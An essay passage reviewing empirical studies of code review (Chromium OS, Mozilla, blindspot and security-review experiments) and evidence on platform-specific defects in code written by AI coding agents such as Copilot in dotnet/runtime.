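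Reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's past reviews were more likely to catch a vulnerability, with an odds ratio of 1.83 between having done none of those reviews and having done all of them. If a reviewer with no history on a file had a 50% chance of catching a vulnerability, one who had taken part in every earlier review would have a chance of about 65%. This example is a simplification, because the statistical model allowed the effect to vary between those two extremes, but the result is the best evidence in any of these studies that familiarity with a file helps reviewers catch defects. The share of the file's code that the reviewer had written made no significant difference, which fits with the smaller effect at Microsoft of having changed a file before.

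Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a vulnerability. The odds ratio was 0.99 for each additional review, and some reviewers had done hundreds. Taken literally, that ratio means a hundred more reviews would cut the odds to about 37% of what they were, though the published figure is rounded, so the true result could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach the special skills that security requires.

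The number of reviewers had no significant effect. Adding reviewers might not help if they all lack the same knowledge, though projects may also send their riskiest changes to more reviewers, which would hide any benefit. The size and purpose of the change mattered more. Each additional directory a change touched lowered the odds of catching a vulnerability by about a quarter, and the odds were 4.55 times higher if the change was a bug fix. The paper describes vulnerabilities in bug fixes as 4.55 times "more likely" to be caught, but 4.55 is an odds ratio, which would raise a 50% chance to 82%.

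Some types of weakness appeared almost entirely among the caught vulnerabilities, and others among the missed ones.

| Type of weakness | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
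| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify where data came from | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to see to recognize each kind of defect. A few lines are often enough to reveal a dangerous function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. A reviewer may have to follow memory through several files to notice that a program uses it after releasing it, and problems with input often appear only when the program runs. This supports the idea that reviewers mainly catch defects visible in the diff.

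But these types don't separate platform-specific defects from others. RegreSSHion would count as a race condition, a type that Chromium OS reviewers seem to catch well, but recognising it took knowledge of glibc or the rules for signal handlers. Git's incomplete check for `.git` would probably count as improper input validation, a type they mostly missed.

### Why these shares are not detection rates

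Reviewers caught 516 of the 890 vulnerabilities in the sample (58%), but this isn't an estimate of the share that Chromium OS reviewers catch in general. This is a case-control study, which compares a group that has a certain outcome with a group that doesn't, and the researchers' collection methods determined the size of each group. A longer list of search words would have produced more caught vulnerabilities, and a more thorough bug tracker would have produced more missed ones. The sample also excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet.

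This problem doesn't necessarily bias an odds ratio. Suppose reviewers who know a file catch 80 vulnerabilities and miss 120, while reviewers who don't know it catch 50 and miss 150. The detection rates are 40% and 25%, and the odds ratio is 2. If researchers find all of the caught vulnerabilities but only half of the missed ones in each group, they will count 80 caught and 60 missed in the first group, and 50 caught and 75 missed in the second. The detection rates would then appear to be 57% and 40%, both far too high, but the odds ratio would still be 2.

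This works only if the missed vulnerabilities are equally easy to find in both groups. That may be roughly true when the groups differ in file familiarity. It is much less plausible when they differ in type of weakness, because the search words included "race", "deadlock" and the names of several dangerous functions, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. A reviewer's objection to `strcpy` counts as a catch even if the call could never have caused harm. If no reviewer objects, the call probably reaches the bug tracker only when someone finds a way to overflow memory with it, and it may well be listed there as a memory error. The perfect score for dangerous functions is therefore partly a result of how the researchers counted.

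### Practice at reviewing, and differences between reviewers

At Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, practice at reviewing seems to have helped reviewers find defects. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) traced bug fixes to the changes that had caused the bugs and found that 54% of 28,127 reviews had approved a change that later needed fixing. This figure leaves out the bugs that reviewers stopped, so it isn't a detection rate. It may also be too high, since Mozilla's tracker doesn't separate bugs from requests for new features.

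Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to approve a faulty change, the opposite of Paul and colleagues' result in Chromium OS. Workload may explain the difference. Kononenko and colleagues measured each person's queue of waiting reviews separately and found that a longer queue went with more missed bugs. Paul and colleagues didn't measure workload, so a large number of past reviews in their data may partly reflect overwork. They also counted only missed vulnerabilities, and most bugs aren't vulnerabilities.

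The Mozilla researchers also counted each reviewer's past reviews within each part of the project. This count dropped out of most of their analyses, often because it overlapped too much with other measures. It remained in the analysis of Firefox for Android, the only one of the three parts they examined separately that is devoted to a single operating system. Among people with the same total number of reviews, those with more experience in Firefox for Android missed slightly more bugs. This doesn't show that knowing Android makes reviewers worse, since the regular Android reviewers may have been given the hardest changes.

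None of these studies could control who reviewed what, but an older experiment at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, did. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, followed 88 formal inspections of a new compiler over 18 months and drew the reviewers for each one at random from a small pool. Team size and the number of sessions had no significant effect on the number of defects found. The reviewers, the programmers who wrote the code and the code together accounted for much more of the variation. The people in the regular pool had all been with the organisation for at least five years and had similar backgrounds, so years of service evidently didn't make inspections equally productive. However, Porter and colleagues had no ready measure of experience and couldn't say what the better reviewers knew.

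Carver's (2003) dissertation, *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, considers why inspectors' results varied widely even when they used the same technique. Possible reasons include knowledge of the subject the software deals with, experience in developing software and experience with inspections. In earlier data, Carver saw signs that detailed instructions helped less experienced inspectors but made experienced ones find fewer defects. Many of the measures concern documents that describe what software should do. Reviewing these requires knowledge of subjects such as banking or air traffic control, which is different from knowing how an operating system behaves.

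### Who gets which review

Outside experiments like Lucent's, someone chooses who reviews each change, and that choice can create or hide a link between experience and results. A manager may give newcomers unfamiliar files to help them learn, so people reviewing a file for the first time may do worse partly because they are new to everything, not just that file. If the most experienced people get the riskiest changes, experience looks less helpful than it is, or even harmful.

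The reviewer's authority may also affect these results. At Microsoft and the smaller company, a comment mostly counted as useful if the author changed the code nearby. Authors may find it harder to ignore a comment from the person who usually approves changes to that file, whether or not the comment is right. This is less of a concern for the Chromium OS result because the researchers read the code to confirm each vulnerability, although they also required the author to accept the reviewer's point.

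In Chromium OS, the person who has done most of a file's past reviews is probably often the person responsible for that part of the system. That person may know the hardware and the operating system as well as the file, and the odds ratio of 1.83 can't separate these kinds of knowledge. It could overstate the effect of familiarity by including the effect of platform knowledge that nobody measured. Turzo and Bosu call for more research before reviewer-recommendation tools rely on file history.

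### From files to platforms

Familiarity with a file can make up for missing platform knowledge when an earlier developer has left some trace of the platform fact in the code. In the OpenSSH flaw, that trace was a guard around the logging call. Someone who had often reviewed the logging file might have remembered the guard and noticed it was gone, even without knowing what it protected against. Git's code contained no comparable hint about Macs, so a reviewer could have read it many times without learning the relevant fact.

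The levelling-off at Microsoft also suggests that reviewers were mostly learning about the project. A reviewer may learn a file's design and a team's conventions in five reviews, but is unlikely to learn how glibc reserves memory. If so, a generalist who kept reviewing the same files would soon gain most of the benefit without becoming a platform specialist. The Microsoft result is stronger evidence against using reviewers who are new to the code than against using generalists.

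The study at the unnamed company came closest to measuring platform knowledge. For each comment, Rahman and colleagues compared the outside libraries used in the file with those used in other files the reviewer had recently written. The typical overlap was zero for both useful and useless comments, and the overall difference was tiny and not statistically significant. Some of their other tests found a link. But having used a library is weak evidence of knowing how it fails, and most comments that lead to a change have nothing to do with libraries.

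That last problem affects all the studies of useful comments. In Turzo and Bosu's study, only about 40 of 2,500 OpenDev comments (1.6%) were about mistakes in how code interacts with libraries, hardware, databases or the operating system. Developers rated such comments among the most valuable, but even if platform specialists wrote nearly all of them, the average usefulness of specialists' comments would barely change. To detect this kind of advantage, researchers have to choose the defects in advance and see who finds them, as they have done with blindspots, which are programming interfaces that don't behave as developers assume.

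## Can general experience replace platform knowledge?

Premise 2 is that general programming skill doesn't supply platform knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing experienced programmers with specialists on a platform that only the specialists know. But several research groups have given developers code with known flaws, and they mostly found that more experienced developers didn't catch more of them. Whether this supports the premise depends on what kind of experience the researchers measured.

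The closest experiments concern blindspots, where the natural way to use a programming interface is unsafe. In *API Blindspots* (2018), Oliveira, Lin and colleagues gave Java puzzles to 109 developers, 70 professionals and 39 students. Each puzzle had a short piece of code, an open question about what it does and a multiple-choice question. Each participant got six puzzles from a pool of 24, four with a blindspot and two without. The researchers told participants they were studying how developers reason about code and didn't mention security.

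### The date puzzle

In one puzzle, developers had to review a function that changes the date on a Windows server. In condensed form, it looks like this:

```
boolean setDate(String date) {
    Process p = Runtime.getRuntime().exec("CMD /C DATE " + date);
    return p.waitFor() == 0;
}
```

The function takes a piece of text, which should be a date, and adds it to the end of a command. `CMD /C` starts the Windows command interpreter, which runs the rest of the line. The function then waits for the command to finish and reports whether it succeeded.

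Developers had to choose among five statements about what could happen if someone called the function with arbitrary text. The correct statement was that the function might do more than change the date. The command interpreter runs the command after `&&` if the one before it succeeds, so if a user enters `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, the server changes its date and then shuts down.

To find the flaw, a reader has to know that the text reaches the interpreter unchecked and that the interpreter gives `&&` a special meaning. The usual Linux command interpreters treat `&&` the same way, so a Linux programmer could find the flaw without knowing much about Windows.

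Other puzzles depend more on the platform. Java's `deleteOnExit` removes a temporary file when the Java runtime shuts down normally, but if the runtime crashes or is killed, the file remains, along with any secrets in it. One of the Python puzzles in a later study used `input()`. In Python 2 this function evaluates whatever the user types as a Python expression, but in Python 3 it just returns the text. The call is dangerous only in Python 2, which makes it a clear platform-specific defect. Still other puzzles involve mistakes that any secure programming course covers.

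### Right answers with and without a blindspot

The Python puzzles come from *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, a 2023 paper by Brun, Lin and colleagues, who repeated the study with 129 other developers and 22 Python interfaces, 16 of them with blindspots. Participants could look things up. They could also have run the code, though none reported doing so. The table gives the share of correct answers to the multiple-choice questions.

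| Language | Developers | Correct without a blindspot | Correct with a blindspot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 109 | 46% | 29% |
| Python | 129 | 74% | 36% |

In the date puzzle, someone guessing at random among the five options would be right 20% of the time. Suppose all the puzzles had five options and everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random. Then a score of 29% would mean developers knew the answer only about 11% of the time, and a score of 36% would mean they knew it 20% of the time. Real guesses aren't random, so these figures are rough.

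The developers chose from a list of possible answers, one of which described the problem. A reviewer of a pull request gets no such list, so the share of developers who would have raised the problem unaided is probably lower than these percentages.

The puzzles with and without blindspots were also different programs and may have differed in difficulty for other reasons. Six of the eight harmless Java puzzles used functions that also appear in the blindspot puzzles, which makes the comparison fairer. With Java, the gap appeared only for functions that handle input and output, such as reading files, and it grew as the code became more complex. With Python, it appeared for all types of function and shrank with complexity. Brun and colleagues speculate that Python developers are careless with code that looks simple. A few unusually hard or easy puzzles could also have produced the pattern.

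After each puzzle, developers rated how difficult, clear and familiar it was and how confident they were in their answer. They rated the blindspot puzzles about the same as the others, even though they got more of them wrong. The evidence is weakest for confidence, because Brun and colleagues had too little data to say whether it differed when they combined the two languages. Still, nothing in the ratings suggests that developers could tell when a puzzle contained a blindspot. This matters because a generalist who feels sure has no reason to open the manual or call in a specialist.

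### Experience made no measurable difference

Both studies included three measures of expertise: years of programming, self-rated skill in the language, and a technical score based on self-rated knowledge of 17 subjects, such as cryptography and networking. None of them predicted how many of the four blindspot puzzles a developer solved.

For Java, this is partly a lack of information. Oliveira and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.81 for years of programming, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.45, so experience could have been a large help or a large handicap. The estimate for Java skill was more precise, at 1.11 with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45.

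For Python, Brun and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They counted values below 0.33 as evidence of no effect, and the values for the three measures were below 0.0001. That is surprisingly strong evidence from 125 people who solved four such puzzles each. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible beforehand, so some caution is warranted about the exact values.

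Brun and colleagues reasonably conclude that having at least one experienced developer review all production code isn't enough, but this doesn't show that a generalist reviews as well as a specialist. Nearly all the Java participants reported at least a working knowledge of Java, and 125 of the 129 Python participants had used Python for two years or more. The study therefore compared more and less experienced users of the same platform, and provides no evidence on how an outsider would do. If long use of Java makes someone a specialist in it, the result is discouraging for specialists too.

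The developers' ratings of how familiar they were with each puzzle's functions could have provided a better test. Brun and colleagues report that familiarity made no difference to success, but they describe testing only whether blindspot puzzles seemed less familiar than the others, not whether developers who knew a function did better on the puzzle that used it. They have published their data, so someone could still run the second test.

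Developers who remembered more words from a list after a delay also solved more of the Python blindspot puzzles. Brun and colleagues suggest that people with better long-term memory recall past trouble with the same functions. If so, their advantage comes from specific knowledge of a function's behaviour. But this was the only significant result among several mental tests, and the Java study's finding that people with a more open personality did better did not recur in the Python study.

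### Thirty reviewers hired to look for vulnerabilities

The developers in the blindspot studies didn't know security was the subject, so some may have missed flaws they could have recognised. That can't explain the results of another experiment, in which researchers hired 30 developers specifically to review a small web application for security. The team published the experiment as a paper in 2013, and it is also part of *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley.

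The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds. In SQL injection, a user's input becomes part of a database command. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven defects. Overall effectiveness was low and varied widely between reviewers. Neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness. However, with only 30 reviewers, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

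Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may therefore have found more real vulnerabilities because they were more willing to report doubtful points, not because they knew more. A detection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an experiment on reviewers should also count false alarms.

These are common web vulnerabilities, and a developer can learn about them without specialising in any one platform. If experience doesn't reliably help even with these, it seems unlikely to help more with obscure facts about one C library. This is an inference, though, because the experiment didn't test any such facts.

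### One cause, two vulnerabilities

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review an invented change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. Of these participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed the change in a browser, with a display like that of the review tool Gerrit. Again, the researchers didn't mention security at first.

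Each participant got one of two versions at random. Both contained a vulnerability because the program didn't check user input.

- In the SQL injection version, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command. Someone who typed `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID would create a condition that is true for every employee.
- In the negative-quantity version, the program multiplied the number of vacation days an employee wanted to buy by a price. Someone who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

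After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| Result | SQL injection | Negative quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Seeing the negative-quantity problem takes no special knowledge. Every programmer knows that a negative number times a positive one is negative, and the multiplication was visible in the code. Yet two thirds of the reviewers missed it even after the warning. Some explained afterwards that they mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug as a control.

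The difference is probably that SQL injection is famous. One participant wrote, "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". A specialist in Linux server software may just as automatically question a `syslog()` call in a signal handler. If so, part of the specialist's advantage is knowing when to ask, and a generalist who could look up the answer in a minute may never think to ask the question.

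Braz and colleagues also found that success in the first review was not significantly associated with years of professional development, Java experience or database work. People who reviewed code more often did better, with odds of success about 2.6 times as high for each step up the answer scale (for instance, from "about once a month" to "about once a week"). So did people who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code. The result for frequent reviewers conflicts with the Chromium OS study, in which people with more past reviews caught fewer vulnerabilities. However, this experiment measured how often people currently reviewed code rather than how many reviews they had done, and its volunteers had no queue of other reviews waiting.

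### Does a checklist add anything to an instruction?

A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether reviewers do better when told to think about security from the start. They asked 150 people to review an invented 160-line change that lets users register for a web service. The change contained two vulnerabilities.

One was an error message that wrote the whole database command, including the user's personal details, to a log file. The other was using MD5 to protect stored passwords. MD5 turns a password into a scrambled value so that the service doesn't have to store the password itself. But computers can calculate MD5 so quickly that anyone who steals the scrambled values can try enormous numbers of passwords until one matches.

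The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group got no special instruction, and another got an instruction to focus on security, with a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers selected and adapted from a list of 78 by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. The shorter one had seven questions, all relevant to this change.

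| Group | Reviewers | Found the log message | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The instruction made a very large difference. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant further improvement, even though both contained questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, adding the tailored checklist could have lowered the detection rate for MD5 by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 28.

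The participants' explanations show why a checklist might fail. One person who had a checklist and missed the MD5 problem wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice". The checklist had directed this reviewer to the right place, but the reviewer didn't know enough to judge what was there. Others used the checklist better. Three said it led them to look for more information, including one who searched Google to find out how strong MD5 is.

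As in the vacation experiment, neither years of development experience nor years of Java experience made a significant difference. People who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to notice the log message, but not MD5. In both experiments the participants were volunteers reviewing code that nobody would run, so they may have taken less care than they would at work.

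### What reviewers think of unprompted

A security instruction can only help reviewers who wouldn't otherwise have looked for security problems, but there seem to be many of them. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people who review code. They first asked what kinds of issues reviewers focus on, without mentioning security. Only 9 (5%) named security, while 23 named performance. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always consider it when reviewing.

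Both answers may be misleading. People who check for security may not think to list it, and few people like to admit ignoring it when asked. Still, the answers fit the registration experiment, where most of the reviewers who received no instruction missed both vulnerabilities. In the interviews, two of the ten developers brought up security without being prompted. Seven assumed that another team or another part of the system handled it.

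Asked what makes security hard to check, survey respondents most often cited a lack of knowledge or training (44 mentions). One respondent wrote that developers often lack the "platform expertise necessary to detect some vulnerabilities". This is one person's opinion, but it is the only direct reference to platform knowledge in any of these studies. Eight respondents mentioned outside libraries, whose code a reviewer doesn't normally see.

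One interviewee, a back-end engineer, described sending a change to the security team when unsure about it. A generalist should probably do the same, but this works only if the reviewer suspects a problem. Another interviewee said of some weak points, "I do not even know that is a point that can be exploited". Only 21 of the 182 survey respondents (12%) said that security experts review their changes, so if a reviewer has no doubts about a change, often nobody else checks it afterwards.

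### Failure to look and failure to know

A reviewer can miss a defect because they aren't looking for that kind of problem or because they don't know the fact that makes the code wrong. The difference matters because a project can fix the first cause with one sentence of instructions.

In the vacation experiment, 28 reviewers missed the SQL injection at first. Thirteen of them found it as soon as they heard that the code contained a vulnerability, so they presumably had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. In the registration experiment, the instruction raised the share who found MD5 from 21% to 61%. This suggests that about 40% of reviewers knew MD5 was unsafe but wouldn't have thought about it on their own. The other 39% missed it despite the instruction, and the most common explanation they gave was a lack of knowledge or experience.

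A similar effect appears when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students had to write a program that stores passwords. None of the students given an ordinary task description stored the passwords securely. Twelve of those whose description asked for a secure solution achieved at least some security.

Reviewers can miss a defect after a prompt even when they know enough to catch it. Some reviewers in the registration experiment overlooked the log message, and the negative-quantity problem needed no knowledge that the reviewers lacked. But a general prompt can't supply a missing fact. Reviewers of Git's original check for `.git` who didn't know that some file systems ignore case would have found nothing to object to, even if someone had told them to think about security. A prompt such as "Consider what this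 does on a Mac" might have helped, but only a person who already suspected the problem would have written it.

Recognising MD5 as a defect is similar to recognising a platform-specific defect in that the reviewer needs a fact that isn't in the diff. But the fact about MD5 concerns cryptography, holds on every platform, and is far better known than how glibc's `syslog()` reserves memory. When told to focus on security, 61% of reviewers recognised MD5. A much smaller share of generalists would probably recognise a defect that depends on an obscure platform fact, and nobody knows what share of specialists would.

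### Two readings of the results on experience

Years of experience did not predict success with blindspots in either language, with web vulnerabilities in the Berkeley study, or in either experiment by Braz's group. A commercial survey had a similar result. According to Dark Reading's *Study* (2013), the security firm Denim Group gave some 600 developers a 15-question quiz on secure coding. The average score was 59%, and developers with more than seven years' experience did no better.

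One reading is that expertise doesn't help much with this kind of defect. Brun and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may be overconfident and read less carefully, which would cancel out the benefit of their experience. The best evidence for this reading is that self-rated skill in Java or Python, which is closer to platform knowledge than years of programming are, didn't help either. If the same is true of real specialists, the case against generalist review is much weaker.

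The researchers may instead have measured the wrong expertise. Someone can write Java for ten years without once using `deleteOnExit`, or use it every week and never see the runtime crash at the wrong moment. The technical score in the blindspot studies has a similar weakness because it covers 17 subjects. A developer who knows only cryptography well would get a low score but might solve every cryptography puzzle.

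Several findings support this second reading. In the registration experiment, only one of the 33 reviewers without an instruction noticed the log message, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Most reviewers who recognised MD5 said they already knew about it. In the vacation experiment, reviewers who knew more about vulnerabilities, had taken security courses or kept up with security news were more likely to find the SQL injection, though these links didn't hold when Braz and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

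*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* reports similar evidence from 159,254 reviews in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Files were less likely to have vulnerabilities if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have vulnerabilities, even after accounting for file size. Reviewers weren't assigned at random, so the files may have differed in other ways, but what the reviewers had worked on seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

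Another reason for caution about the blindspot results is statistical. Each developer's score was the number of correct answers to four hard multiple-choice questions. If many of the correct answers were lucky guesses, chance strongly affected the scores, and even a good measure of expertise would predict them poorly.

The second reading seems more likely. It fits what the reviewers said about their successes and failures, and it explains why specific kinds of experience sometimes helped when years of experience didn't. It also supports premise 2, since someone can evidently program for a long time without learning the relevant facts. But the case against generalist review also requires specialists to do noticeably better, and these experiments barely address that. The closest evidence is that two security engineers reviewed the code before the registration experiment began, at the researchers'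 request, and both found both vulnerabilities. Two people are far too few for a comparison, and they specialized in security rather than in a platform.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would have specialists and generalists review the same changes, in which researchers had planted platform-specific defects. The main difficulty is that specialists may also be better programmers overall, or more careful readers. Researchers could address this by recruiting specialists in two platforms and having everyone review changes for both. For example, 50 developers of Linux server software and 50 iPhone developers could each review four changes for Linux and four for the iPhone. Every participant would be a specialist for half the changes and a generalist for the other half.

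The changes should come from a coding agent and be of three types:

- changes with a platform-specific defect
- changes with a generic bug
- changes with no known defect, to count false alarms

If finding platform-specific defects depends on platform knowledge, reviewers should find more of them on their own platform than on the other, but about the same number of generic bugs on each. If they find platform-specific defects equally well on both platforms, premise 2 is wrong. If they find few of these defects on either, specialists won't solve the problem and projects need another safeguard.

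The researchers should tell half of the participants to look for platform problems, without hinting at which ones. That would show how much of the generalists' disadvantage comes from not looking. They should also let everyone read documentation and run code, as they could at work, and record whether they do. After the reviews, a short test could establish whether each participant knew the fact behind each defect. Comparing the test results with the defects each participant caught, which the blindspot studies never did, would be more informative than asking people how many years they have been programming.

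The experiment could be modest in size. By a standard calculation, about 93 reviews per group would give an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 50% and 30%. Telling 40% from 30% would take about 350 per group. If each person did several reviews, researchers would need fewer participants, but not proportionally fewer, because reviews by the same person tend to be similar.

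Choosing the defects may be harder than finding the reviewers. Researchers normally check that a planted defect can be found, as Braz and colleagues did with their security engineers. If they use platform specialists for this check and discard whatever the specialists miss, they bias the experiment in the specialists' favor. It would be fairer to use defects that were discovered through crashes, attacks or user complaints, whether or not any reviewer could have caught them. Both groups might miss some of these defects, since OpenSSH's developers overlooked regreSSHion for more than three years. The defects would also have to resemble those that coding agents produce, in kind and in proportion, which requires knowing what agents get wrong on particular platforms.

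## Platform-specific defects in code written by agents

Premise 3 is that coding agents write platform-specific defects often enough to matter. The rate is unknown, because nobody seems to have had specialists count such defects in a large sample of agents' changes. There is better evidence on why agents might write them. For one platform, the hosted database service Supabase, two researchers counted how many applications had a particular defect.

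### One operating system at a time

An agent can catch platform-specific defects by running its code only if it has access to the target platform. GitHub's Copilot agent works in a Linux environment by default, so it can write code for Windows but can't test it there.

GitHub has loosened this restriction in stages. In October 2025, it announced that companies could run the agent on their own machines (*Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners*, 2025). In February 2026, it added support for Windows, which a project can select with a setup file. The agent's built-in firewall doesn't work on Windows, so GitHub recommends Windows only where the customer can control the network in some other way (*Use Copilot coding agent with Windows projects*, 2026). Since April, administrators have been able to choose the default machine for a whole organisation (*Organization runner controls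 for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Each task still starts one environment, so a project that must work on both Windows and Linux presumably has to test the other system separately.

The instructions that agents follow can also assume a particular operating system. Many agents use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a certain kind of job. *SkillBridge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,090 public skills for problems on Linux, macOS and Windows. A skill might tell the agent to run a type of script that Windows can't run without extra software, or to use a `date` command option that macOS lacks but Linux has.

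Xu and colleagues read the skills first, tested the suspicious ones on Linux and macOS, and confirmed 38 such problems in 185 test runs. They estimate that random testing would have taken about 865 runs, which implies that roughly 4% of the cases in that pool had a problem. People may have written many of the skills, and an AI agent judged the cause of each failure, so the 4% is not a defect rate for agents' code. Most of these problems are easy to notice because the task fails.

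### Old knowledge and shared mistakes

A language model learns about platforms from text written before a certain date, and platforms change afterwards. For example, a model that learned mostly from discussions of glibc from before its 2017 locking change could underestimate the danger of regreSSHion, as could a reviewer with outdated knowledge. The text also presumably covers Linux servers far more than AIX. Agents can look up current documentation, but only if something prompts them to check. These explanations are plausible, though I know of no experiment that separates them from other causes.

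Tests should catch some of these mistakes, but the agent often writes the tests too. If an agent had written Git's original check for `.git`, it would probably have tested that Git rejects `.git`, seen the test pass, and never tried `.Git`. Microsoft describes a worse problem from its dotnet/runtime project, where the agent sometimes treated existing wrong behaviour as correct when writing tests, so a later fix looks like a new bug. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with 49.9% in a sample of people's merged changes.

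Many tests also replace part of the system with a mock, a stand-in that behaves as the test's author expects. If an agent mistakes a wait function's unit for milliseconds, its mock of that function will probably use milliseconds too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) cites a study by Hora and colleagues in which 36% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) added or altered mocks, compared with 26% of people's. These shares presumably cover only commits that touch tests, since just 23% of agents' commits changed test files. The figures include mocks of any part of a system, so they don't show how often agents mock a platform.

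### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft's account of dotnet/runtime gives the most detail on how an agent handles several platforms. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, the maintainers had Copilot open 878 pull requests. Of these, 535 were merged, 253 were closed without merging, and 90 were still open. Excluding the open ones, 67.9% were merged, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft staff and 79.7% for outside contributors.

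These groups did different work because the maintainers chose the agent's tasks and kept more of the complex ones for themselves. Many of the closed requests also weren't faulty. Microsoft used a language model to sort the 253 closed requests by reason, and it attributed 112 to inactivity or abandonment and only 41 to the wrong approach.

Success also depended on the task:

| Task | Pull requests | Success rate |
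|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

At first the agent couldn't run its code, because a firewall blocked packages the project needs and the agent had no build instructions. Its pull requests succeeded 38.1% of the time before the first changes to this setup and 69% of the time afterward. Microsoft attributes the improvement mainly to preparation. But the earlier figure covers at most 24 pull requests, and the models and the choice of tasks also improved. Still, it makes sense that an agent does worse when it can't build or test its code, and an agent on Linux has much the same problem when it writes code for Windows.

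Microsoft doesn't break down its figures by operating system or processor, but it reports that the agent made more mistakes in the project's C++ code than in its C# code. Much of the C++ code has separate versions for different systems. The mistakes there included memory management errors and missing platform guards like the one OpenSSH lost. Microsoft doesn't say how many guards were missing.

Microsoft warns that the high success rates for this part of the project come from a few carefully chosen tasks. For platform-specific code in general, the maintainers mostly used AI tools on their own machines instead of the cloud agent. Windows support had arrived by the time of the account, but the project hadn't yet been able to use it. The record is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would have made platform errors if people had assigned it such work freely.

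Some platform-specific work succeeded. In January 2026, Toub discussed possible approaches with Copilot, then had the agent speed up file searches by making better use of a Windows function. The project merged the change. The agent also had a 90% success rate in the library that connects .NET programs to code outside .NET, though it submitted only 11 pull requests there.

The project's instructions now specify that the agent works on Linux, so it may note in a pull request that it couldn't test the Windows part and that a person should. This warning is useful to a generalist reviewer, but the agent can give it only if it recognises that the code depends on Windows, and Git's check for `.git` looked as if it would work on any platform.

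Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). That is mildly reassuring, but revert counts exclude defects that people repaired without reverting the change or haven't noticed yet. This record covers only ten months, and regreSSHion went unnoticed for more than three years.

### Why acceptance doesn't measure defects

Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS*, studied 2,901 pull requests that agents submitted to 98 Android and 95 iOS projects between May and November 2025. The Android projects accepted 71.0% of theirs, and the iOS projects accepted 63.7%.

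On Android, acceptance rates ranged from 76.8% for OpenAI's Codex to 28.0% for Copilot. Android projects accepted every translation and 88% of user interface changes, but a significantly smaller share of changes to code structure or build settings. On iOS, neither the agent nor the type of task significantly affected acceptance rates.

Agents may write worse code for iPhones. Apple's development tools run only on Macs, so an agent on Linux can't build and test an ordinary iPhone app. But the gap might also reflect which agents people used on each platform, or stricter reviewers on iOS. The study didn't compare the agents' pull requests with ones written by people, and only 547 of the agents' pull requests were for iOS.

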